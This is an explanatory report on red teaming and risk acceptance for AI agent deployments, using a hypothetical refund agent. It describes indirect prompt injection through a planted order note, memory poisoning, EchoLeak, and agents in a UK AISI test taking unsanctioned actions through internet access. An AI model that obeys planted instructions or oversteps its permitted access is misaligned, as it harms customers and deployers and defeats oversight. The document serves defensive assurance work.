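# Independent red teaming and formal risk acceptance for high-assurance AI agent deployments

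## What an AI agent deployment is and what assurance means

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out. It can look up records, run other programs, write files, send messages or pay out money, and a person may see the result only afterwards, if at all. An agent deployment is the use of such software on live systems, where a mistake can directly affect customers, accounts or equipment. The organisation that deploys the agent therefore needs evidence of how it behaves and someone accountable for any remaining risk.

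In independent red teaming, people outside the control of the builders and sellers attack the agent, with permission, to find out how it fails. Their findings form part of the evidence. In formal risk acceptance, a named person with the authority to decide records that the organisation will go ahead despite a stated risk. Neither practice began with AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Risk acceptance comes from safety engineering. Applying either practice to an AI agent requires some care in defining what is being tested.

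### The agent system

When people say "the AI", they usually mean the model, the trained program at the centre. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system, which combines one or more models with other components for practical use. Similarly, an *agent system* is a model together with the prompts, tools, permissions, memory, data, safeguards and people with which it runs. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) calls nearly the same thing a "configured system" and argues that a decision to deploy is always about this system, never about the model. *R-BED* is one independent researcher's proposal and has had no field trial, but a simple hypothetical case is enough to support this claim.

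A shop might deploy a customer-service agent of the sort Srivastava describes. The agent reads policy documents and customer records, answers questions, and can start a refund up to a fixed limit once the customer has logged in. Larger refunds need a person's approval. The agent then opens an order record containing a note that the customer wrote to look like an instruction from head office to refund the order in full and add compensation. The model treats the note as a real instruction and calls the refund tool with an amount over the limit. Its reply to the customer is polite and states the shop's policy correctly.

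What happens next depends on the rest of the deployment. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the prompt, the refund goes through. If the payment server checks every amount against the limit, and the model cannot change that check, the server rejects the call. If the call goes to a human approver, the outcome depends on whether that person reads the request or clicks through a queue of hundreds. If the tool can only draft refunds for the morning shift to send, the note wastes a few minutes of the shop's time. The model behaves identically in all four cases, so testing the model alone cannot show which outcome will occur.

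*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety over several turns of conversation, defines the object of evaluation as S = (M, H, E), where M is the model, H is the harness (the layer of control software around the model) and E is the environment in which the agent acts. Safety is a property of all three in combination. Older tests of model safety could ignore H and E because the model could not change its environment, for example by altering a file or a permission, and the evaluator had only its answer to judge.

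The system's boundary is less obvious. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, treats agents as hybrids of ordinary software and AI models. Some have no memory, some remember for one session, and some remember across sessions. Some have a known set of tools, while others can use arbitrary ones, which third parties may have written. An agent that can use arbitrary tools has no fixed configuration to approve. *Boiling the Frog* notes that poisoned entries in a memory or knowledge base can steer what an agent does later. A system with lasting memory can therefore become different from the one that testers examined, even if nobody changes its code. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), another survey, lists components that are easy to forget because they matter only when something goes wrong: restrictions on what each tool may access, monitors for abnormal behaviour,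 and means of undoing an action.

Tests of the model are still useful. A developer can run them once on behalf of thousands of customers, and any weakness they reveal gives testers something to check in every system that uses the model. But they can't establish whether a particular deployment is safe. The refund agent may be unsafe even if its model passes every test, and a weakness in the model may do no harm if the payment server blocks improper refunds.

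### High assurance

A *high-assurance deployment* is one that could cause harm severe or irreversible enough that the organisation must argue from evidence that it is safe, both before and throughout its use. A similar term from older engineering is the safety-critical system, whose failure could cost lives or do significant damage to property or the environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses this definition and finds that the most capable AI systems meet it in some deployments. The deployment matters because the same model may plan holidays at one company and adjust drug doses at another.

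Consequence covers severity (how bad the harm is for whoever suffers it), reversibility (whether anyone can undo it) and reach (how many people or accounts it touches, and for how long). Srivastava classes a consequence as high if it is severe or irreversible. The stray refund ranks as moderate, since the shop can get some of the money back. The refund agent still falls in the high class because it might show one customer's account data to another, which is also only moderate in severity but can't be undone.

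That classification does not depend on reach, although Srivastava asks for a worst-case scenario for any system with authority to act at scale. Reach arguably deserves more weight, because an agent that makes the same ten-pound error on every account it handles may affect a great many accounts before anyone notices, even though it does no severe harm to any one customer.

High assurance is a requirement on the evidence about a system, so no vendor can ship it as a feature. Feakins and colleagues describe how safety engineers use "safety integrity levels". The engineers first assess the risk, then derive the level the system must reach, and then work out how to reach it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) applies levels to the audit itself, with four AI Assurance Levels that range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that can withstand deception. Good safeguards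 do not reduce the evidence required. Srivastava classifies a system by what it could do if no safeguards were credited. Otherwise, a company could cite a safeguard to avoid having to test it.

### Red teaming and its neighbours

Several activities produce evidence about an agent system, and people often use their names interchangeably. The easiest way to tell them apart is by the question each is used to answer.

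| Activity | Question | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark evaluation | How well does the system do on a fixed set of tasks? | What share of standard customer requests does it handle correctly? |
| Penetration testing | Can an attacker break into the computers or the network? | Can an outsider reach the payment server or steal a password? |
| Red teaming | How could the system fail, or help someone do harm, in real use? | Can a note, a long conversation or a tired approver lead to a refund that the shop should not pay? |
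| Audit | Does the organisation or system conform to a stated standard, policy or procedure? | Did the shop follow its own rule on approvals? |
| Certification | Will a certifying body attest that the organisation meets a standard? | Does the shop's way of managing AI meet ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems? |

"Evaluation" on its own is broader than the first row. Bengio and colleagues use it for any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or impact, which includes red teaming. A benchmark is a narrow, standardised evaluation whose fixed tasks allow comparison between systems but limit what it can show. Their report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

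The planted note shows how these activities differ. A penetration test could find nothing wrong, because nobody broke in. The attack arrived as text that the agent has to read to do its job, and the agent acted on it with its own valid credentials. An auditor might find that the shop had followed all its written rules. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation's management system, so it stays valid whether or not this agent stays within its limit. A benchmark would catch the problem if its designers had thought of such a note in advance, while a red team can keep rewording the note until one version works. But red teamers look for the cases most likely to break the system, so their findings are a poor guide to how the agent performs in ordinary use.

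People disagree about how much a red team should take on. Majumdar and colleagues object that most AI red teaming probes a finished model for bad outputs. They want to return to red teaming as critical thinking, in which people from several disciplines ask what the builders did or left undone that could lead to failure in practice. This work would begin before there is anything to test. The refund example strongly supports their case for looking at the whole system. Starting early is good advice for a developer, but it comes too late for an approver who has a finished agent to judge. The approver needs a red team with a narrower job, which is to deliberately attack or stress this system and document each failure, along with the configuration and conditions in which it appeared.

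### Risk before and after safeguards

Feakins and colleagues take their basic vocabulary from the international guide on safety terms. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. The refund agent's power to pay out money based on text it has read is a hazard, even when nothing goes wrong. *Inherent risk* is the risk of a deployment before any safeguards are taken into account. For the refund agent, this means the risk to the shop and its customers if the agent had its planned tools and access but no server check, approver or monitor.

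*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists three variants of the definition, two of which refer to the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures or controls. Suppose the shop has installed a fraud monitor but never tested it. On a literal reading of "applied", the monitor reduces the residual risk from the day it goes live. A stricter definition credits only safeguards that someone has shown to work, so the monitor would not reduce the residual risk until a test showed that it worked. High-assurance work needs the stricter definition. Srivastava adopts it and adds that the record should give residual risk as an upper bound or state openly that nobody can estimate it, and that a missing entry should never be taken to mean zero.

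*Risk acceptance* is an authorized person's decision to proceed despite a stated residual risk. Feakins and colleagues call that person the risk owner or duty holder, who chooses whether to accept the risk or spend more on reducing it. Neither accepting a risk nor insuring against it reduces the risk, and Srivastava forbids recording either as a reduction of harm.

Before accepting a risk, the risk owner needs a reason to believe the estimate of it. An *assurance case*, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. In a small assurance case for the refund agent, the claim might be that no refund above the limit reaches a customer without approval. The argument would be that every payment passes through a server check that the model cannot alter, and the evidence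 would be a record of the red team's attempts to force payments past it. This structure lets reviewers challenge each part of the case. One might point out, for example, that an older payment route skips the server. Such a reason for doubt is called a *defeater*.

Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", where the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. They also object that many safety cases for advanced AI amount to a claim that tests at release found nothing bad. They draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and testing is only one step in the argument. A company that buys a model and knows little about its training will struggle to meet that standard in full, so its argument has to rest more heavily on what it controls, such as permissions, limits and approvals.

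### Failure and harm

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* defines a failure as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function. Harm is a loss that somebody suffers. A risk estimate that equates the two will count failures that harm nobody and miss harm that occurs without a failure.

Many failures harm no one, as when the model attempts the over-limit refund and the payment server rejects it. These failures are also easy to miss because, as Srivastava points out, an agent's final answer can be correct even when an earlier step exceeded the agent's authority.

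*Engineering a Safer World* illustrates harm without failure with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The onboard software interpreted the signals as a touchdown and shut down the descent engines, causing the spacecraft to crash. The legs and software had both met their specifications, but the designers had not considered how they would interact. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson bases a method of hazard analysis on the same observation, that accidents can come from unsafe interactions among components that have not failed.

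Agent systems can cause harm in many ways without any part failing. A customer might split one large, unjustified refund claim into ten small ones. The agent handles each request by the rules, the server confirms that each amount is under the limit, and the shop loses the full sum. An agent can also cause harm without being misused, by correctly applying a refund policy that is unfair to customers who cannot produce a receipt. Srivastava distinguishes between harm from intended behaviour, harm from misuse and harm that follows a failure, since each calls for different evidence.

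The number of failures in a red team's report is therefore not a measure of harm. To estimate harm, an analyst has to know how often that kind of failure gets past the safeguards and how much damage it does when it gets through. A report with no failures does not rule out harm either. A red team that looks for bad outcomes as well as broken rules might well discover the ten small claims, but finding the unfair policy would probably take someone who knows the shop's customers.

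### From test to decision, and back again

A high-assurance deployment follows a fixed sequence of steps. A red team tests a stated configuration and reports its findings. Analysts use the findings and other evidence to estimate the residual risk and how uncertain that estimate is. The accepting authority, the person or body entitled to decide at that level of risk, compares the estimate with the risk the organisation will tolerate, and accepts, limits or refuses. Acceptance leads to an *authorization*, which is recorded permission to operate that configuration for a stated purpose and period, under stated conditions.

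The evidence starts to go out of date as soon as the agent goes live. *Continuous evaluation*, which means repeated testing and monitoring after approval, checks whether the evidence still holds. If something goes wrong, investigators use *forensics*, the collection and analysis of preserved evidence, to establish what happened and why. Their conclusions go to the accepting authority, who must decide again whether to accept the risk. The US military's system-safety standard, as reproduced on AcqNotes' *element 7 accept risk and document* page, requires a fresh acceptance if mishap reports or user feedback show that a known risk is higher or lower than previously thought.

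An accident or a change to the system can reopen the decision. In Srivastava's example, one over-limit refund that goes through invalidates the refund agent's authorization. A new version of the model, the refund tool or the payment check also invalidates it, even if nothing has gone wrong.

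## What makes a red team independent

Whoever signs an authorization relies on the red team's findings, and so needs to know who could have influenced them. A red team is *independent* when it is free from the control and interests of those who build, sell or approve the system under test. It can be independent in one respect and not in another. The shop with the refund agent could hire an outside security firm that gains nothing from the launch, but allow it only two days and a short list of permitted attacks, which would leave it little chance of finding anything. Or the shop could give its own staff a month and full access to the payment server. They could find almost everything, but would have a reason not to if their bonuses depended on the agent going live on time.

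Most of the public evidence about these arrangements comes from companies that develop the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI. In autumn 2026 both agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises, and many of the terms became public. A company that only deploys an agent has to settle the same terms with its red team.

### The parts of independence

Payment is the most familiar part of independence. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many assessors are small organisations, which can come to rely on regular contracts from a single AI company. Assessors can also hold equity in the company or receive bonuses linked to its results. Some skilled assessors used to work at AI companies and usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Koivula and Tlaie add that research on financial auditing has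 found that such incentives push findings towards what management would like, even when nobody commits fraud.

Whoever sets the scope of a test decides which failures the red team can find. OpenAI's first agreement with METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, covers misbehaviour in a single training run, according to the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The run is OpenAI's largest to date using reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). Within it, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. A client can also restrict a test by supplying the test cases itself, even if it lets testers look anywhere. The client then learns only how the system handles problems the client had already thought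 of.

A developer that grants an evaluator access can usually withdraw it. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, but excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If a developer can end such an arrangement at will, the evaluator has a reason to keep the developer content, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

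The right to publish determines who learns of a finding. CNA reported that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact some of that information and they may publicly challenge the redactions. The top tier, which includes METR, combines employee-like access with similar publication rights. For a private deployment such as the shop's, publication matters less than whether the report reaches the accepting authority unedited. A project manager who can soften the report before the approver sees it has much the same power as a developer who can veto publication.

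Other business between a red team and the company it tests can threaten the team's independence more than the fee for the test. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, also earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud. The prospect of a later job at the company can have a similar effect on an assessor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for outside assessors.

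### Five arrangements compared

Contracts differ, so the entries in this table describe the usual position.

| | Internal team with its own reporting line | Paid contractor | Nonprofit that takes no fee | Embedded evaluator | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, through salaries | The client, through fees | Donors | The company or donors | Taxpayers |
| Who sets the scope | The head of the testing function | The client, in the contract | Both sides, by negotiation | Both sides, by negotiation | The institute, as far as the developer or the law allows |
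| Who can withdraw access | Senior management | The client | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless a law compels access |
| Who chooses the methods | The team | The contractor, within the budget | The nonprofit | The evaluator, within the agreed access | The institute |
| Who may publish | Senior management | Usually the client | The nonprofit, after any agreed redactions | The evaluator, sometimes only with approval | The institute, within its agreements and secrecy rules |
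| Other shared interests | Careers, shares and bonuses | Often other contracts with the client | Free use of models, staff from the industry | Those of the evaluator's employer | The government may buy or promote AI |

An internal team with its own reporting line answers to someone other than the head of the product, perhaps a committee of the board. Its members know the system as insiders, and their immediate superior is not responsible for the launch date, but they still work for a company that wants to launch.

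An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. The company may or may not fund the evaluator. At Anthropic, donors fund METR's evaluators, while Anthropic funds those from Accenture, a consulting company.

One organisation can also fit several columns. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens (units of model use) from the companies. Its donors include the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. A publicly funded government institute doesn't rely on client fees, but unless it has a legal power to inspect, it depends on developers for access to unreleased models, as METR does.

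### The argument for outside testers

The argument for independence has three premises: builders gain when a test finds little, outsiders do not share that interest, and outsiders can see enough of the system to judge it. If all three are true, an outsider's report deserves more trust than the builder's own.

Builders want a clean report shortly before a launch, when a serious finding means delay and expense. They also want to find faults, because a failure in use can cost more than a repair. For example, OpenAI has an arrangement with Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety. A builder therefore gains most by learning about a weakness early and keeping it private. This makes an internal red team useful for finding and fixing problems, but its clean report is weaker support for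 an approval. Builders also have less incentive to look hard when the losses would fall on someone else, so the shop would notice missing money sooner than it would notice one customer seeing another's account data.

Payment most directly threatens the claim that outsiders do not share the builder's interest. A contractor who wants more work has a reason to please the client, even if the current fee is fixed. Donor funding removes that problem, but the red team still depends on the developer for future access, since only the developer can provide an unreleased model and its training records.

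Personal ties also remain. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Ties to former colleagues could make an evaluator lenient, while funders who already believe AI is dangerous would more plausibly encourage alarming findings. That bias would not favour the builder, so readers of a report have to consider more than the evaluator's independence from the builder.

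Outsiders often struggle to see enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. In November the company signed agreements with METR, Goodfire and two other research groups, Apollo Research and Transluce. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes what was missing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Von Arx's objection is that employees tell outsiders what they have missed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*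 (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some of the access is also considerable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models among the resources assessors may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. They will examine training, test results and internal use, and whether a monitor could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing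 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Both groups have enough access to investigate their chosen questions, but not to find problems elsewhere in the company. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

The shortage of skilled evaluators makes independence harder to achieve. The people who best understand these systems mostly work for the companies that build them, so an outside group often has to recruit former insiders and accept their ties to those companies. Excluding everyone who has worked in the industry would avoid these conflicts of interest, but the remaining evaluators would not know where to look for flaws.

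A deployer can give outsiders more access than these examples suggest. The shop controls its refund agent's permissions, logs and payment server, and can show all of them to an outside red team. Only the model's internals and training stay with the vendor. If the shop allows it, the team can therefore see enough to answer most questions about the deployed system. If the team can't examine the system around the model, that is usually the shop's choice.

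### Accenture and the open letter

Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic published *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) on 18 September, six days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators in an essay. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes red teaming models and testing their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity.

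On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, should not own or govern the evaluator. The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them and should accept no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

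Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. The signatories' conditions would allow that, because they rule out only payment that depends on the findings. But even with a fixed fee, future payment can depend on the findings if the client decides whether to renew the contract. Accenture has a lot of revenue at stake in a five-year programme of this size.

The condition on other business is harder for Accenture to satisfy. In its announcement, Anthropic cites Accenture's work helping businesses and governments deploy AI as a reason to choose the firm, since it knows how enterprises use models. The same work gives Accenture an interest in customers continuing to regard those models as safe to deploy. Whether Accenture has "significant commercial business" with AI developers depends on how much it earns from them apart from the evaluation, and the signatories' conditions, as reported, set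 no threshold.

Accenture's size gives it some protection, because a large consultancy can survive losing a client and a small nonprofit that lives on one contract cannot. Arthur Andersen was also large, however, and was still too accommodating to Enron. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the partnership is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers. Having more clients would make Accenture less dependent on any one of them, but more dependent on the industry.

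Anthropic conceded part of the objection. It said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, set out the company's own test of independence, which is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The post also announced employee-like access for METR. CNA reported that Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So by October, METR, which took no fee from Anthropic, had more access than the evaluator Anthropic was paying.

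The available evidence shows that Accenture has a conflict of interest, but nobody has shown that it changed a finding, and the firm's evaluators may be rigorous. An approver should treat a serious finding from such a firm as strong evidence, because the firm had no commercial reason to invent it. A clean report needs more support, such as the full record of attempts or a second team's results.

### A market for auditors

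Some advocates of outside testing want the government to license private auditors. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, proposes that the government set the safety outcomes it wants and license *independent verification organisations* to check for them. A developer could opt in, choose a licensed verifier and, once certified, gain partial protection from liability. A verifier that failed to ensure those outcomes could lose its licence. Freedman argues that this would separate technical facts from political decisions. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar scheme in 2023, in which private regulators could also impose meaningful penalties on developers.

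In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl answers Freedman with the example of credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crash, banks packaged loans and paid agencies to rate the packages. If an analyst thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government certification, as Freedman's verifiers would. But a strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for a lax rating came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to respond to the same incentives by checking only the minimum the rules require and competing on speed and cost.

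He doubts that punishment would correct this. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000. Arthur Andersen's customers left it after Enron, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He also doesn't trust customers to insist on strict checks. People who buy a building want it to survive a fire, but some buyers of AI might take a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer focuses on features.

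A verifier could lose its licence for lax work, and Hadfield and Clark's penalties would let it discipline a bad client without giving up the client's revenue. The developer would still choose the verifier under both measures. The threat of losing a licence also works only if the government can recognise lax verification before an accident exposes it, which requires much of the expertise the government hoped to obtain from the market.

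The better case for a market is that it could relieve the shortage of evaluators. Fortune (2026) published this argument in August in support of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would have outside experts judge whether AI companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Steady demand would attract engineers, security researchers, auditors and eventually insurers to a field whose experts now mostly work for the developers. This is plausible, but a large profession can still defer to the companies it assesses, as the rating agencies did.

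Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science of testing. That seems too strong. A licensing body could plant known faults in test systems, see which verifiers find them, and give those verifiers a larger share of the assignments, so verifiers would still compete to find faults.

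Insurance can also change the incentive. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which was the beginning of the TÜV inspection bodies. An association that insures the boilers it inspects loses money when an inspector misses a crack, whereas the rating agencies had no comparable stake in the loans they rated.

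Even a single shop can end up choosing testers for their leniency. If its product manager hires the red team and decides whether to hire it again, the red team has a reason to go easy on the product, just as a rating agency does when it is paid by the issuer it rates. The shop can avoid this by letting the approver's office choose the testers and pay them from a separate budget.

### What the rules require

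In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies undertook to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Questions of funding, access and reporting were still open in October, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI cited it in November. In thezvi's view, OpenAI's terms plausibly satisfy the accord even though they fall well short of Altman's promise. If so, a company can comply with the accord while choosing its own evaluator, approving the team and limiting what they see.

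Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act specifies when developers need an independent assessment. Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 also concern outside auditors. A company doing business in either state should check the current text and status of both measures, because a voluntary national accord does not override state law.

### Safe harbours and confidentiality

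Some outsiders test AI systems uninvited and risk being sued or losing their accounts. A *safe harbour* is an advance promise not to punish people for specified conduct, in this case good-faith safety research. Sumability's *AI Researchers Call for Safe Harbor to Allow Independent Safety Testing* summarises an earlier letter, also with more than 100 signatories, calling on companies including OpenAI and Meta to offer legal and technical safe harbours. The legal one would protect researchers from lawsuits, and the technical one would stop companies from banning their accounts for testing.

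Such promises strengthen independence because the researcher no longer depends on the developer's goodwill. They do little to improve access, since an uninvited tester can reach only what the public can reach. An invited red team may need a safe harbour too. The shop can permit attacks on its refund agent, but the attack text also passes through the model vendor's service, and the vendor might treat it as abuse and suspend the account. The shop should therefore get the vendor's permission before the test.

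The people who talk to evaluators also need protection. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Whichever account is correct, an assessor who relies on interviews will learn less from employees who fear for their jobs.

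Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. An evaluator may learn trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, and its own computers can become a target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its public infrastructure in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it counted both incidents as near misses. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

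Evaluators need confidential conversations with employees and the right to tell readers what the company has made them leave out. METR proposed both in October. At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

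METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is a severe test of this compromise. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Their agreement allowed METR to say so, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know that they are relying on METR's judgement but cannot check it, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An accepting authority inside a company should not be in that position, because testers can show the person accepting the risk what they must keep out of a public report.

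### A four-level scale

Srivastava proposes a scale that records independence as a single entry beside each piece of evidence. I0 means the team that builds or operates the system assessed it. I1 means a separate team in the same reporting line did, and I2 means an internal function with its own reporting line did. I3 means the assessor was an external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. Like the rest of his framework, the scale is one author's unvalidated proposal.

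A short label helps an approver see at once when a claim about a dangerous failure rests only on the builders' word. Srivastava also notes that independence does not make evidence correct. But the scale has no level for an external contractor that depends commercially on the outcome. Such a firm falls short of I3, and the lower levels all describe people inside the organisation. Many paid red teams would fall into this gap, and Accenture might be one of them. The scale also does not account for access or scope. An outside team with two days and a list of permitted attacks could receive an I3, while an internal team that spent a month on the system could receive an I1.

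The rules that use the scale set a fairly low minimum. Where a system could cause severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava requires some evidence from a party above I0, and an approver who is neither the evaluator nor the business owner. A safeguard reaches the highest assurance level only if a party at I2 or I3 verifies the evidence that it works. Srivastava expects safeguards against the gravest harms to reach that level, but the minimum he requires is one assurance level lower. The shop could therefore meet the minimum with a separate team whose members report to the same manager as the refund agent's builders.

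## What the red team examines in an agent system

Even independent testers will learn little if they are only told to "test the agent", because no test could confirm or refute a claim as broad as "the refund agent is secure". They need narrower claims, each about one part of the system and worded so that an observation could show it to be false. The table gives one such claim for each of nine layers, using the shop's refund agent as the example.

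| Layer | Claim under test | Kind of test | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and goals | The agent keeps to its task when the task is hard or the instructions are silent | Give it impossible, ambiguous and conflicting requests | It acts outside its task to reach its goal |
| Untrusted inputs | Text that the agent reads as data does not direct its actions | Plant instructions in order notes, emails and web pages | A tool call that serves the planted text |
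| Tools and their arguments | Each tool rejects values outside its limits, whoever sends them | Call the tools directly with wrong amounts, wrong accounts and repeated requests | A tool accepts a forbidden call |
| Credentials and permissions | The agent's credentials open only what a refund requires | Log in with them and try everything else | Access to an unrelated customer's record or an administrator's function |
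| Memory and retrieval | Nothing written in one customer's session alters another's | Plant an entry in one session and watch later ones | A later action changes because of the entry |
| Links between agents | A message from another agent carries no authority that its sender lacks | Send requests from a low-privilege agent to a high-privilege one | The second agent does what the first could not |
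| Human approval | Approvers understand each request and reject improper ones | Mix improper requests into a normal working queue | An approver passes one, or the action goes ahead without an answer |
| Monitoring | The monitor raises an alarm while somebody can still act | Stage violations without warning the staff on duty | No alarm, or an alarm after the money has gone |
| Stopping and reversal | Staff can halt the agent and undo its recent actions within a set time | Stop it in the middle of a task, then restore the accounts | An action after the stop, or a change that nobody can undo |

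Some of these claims concern ordinary software, and one counterexample disproves them. If the payment server accepts a single over-limit call, its check does not work. Models and people behave less consistently, so with enough attempts some planted note will probably steer the model and some tired approver will pass a bad request. The shop should state claims about models and people as failure rates and decide beforehand what rate it could tolerate. Where even one failure would be too many, it needs a check that depends on neither the model nor a person.

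### The layers in practice

Gaps in an agent's instructions can matter as much as errors in them. In one cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. AISI had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools, but it had not told them how they were allowed to use it. According to OpenAI, AISI identified this omission as a potential contributing cause of the unsanctioned actions that followed. A red team can look for similar gaps by listing everything the agent can do and checking whether the instructions cover each item. The refund agent's prompt, for example, might limit refunds but never mention vouchers.

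The customer's note in the order record is an *indirect prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material that the agent reads. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) study an attacker who has one chance to place such text and cannot change the user's request or intervene later. Even this attacker can do serious damage, and they cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a crafted email make the assistant retrieve and leak sensitive company information. To test this layer at the shop, the team has to find every field that a stranger can fill in, including the delivery name and the text on an uploaded receipt.

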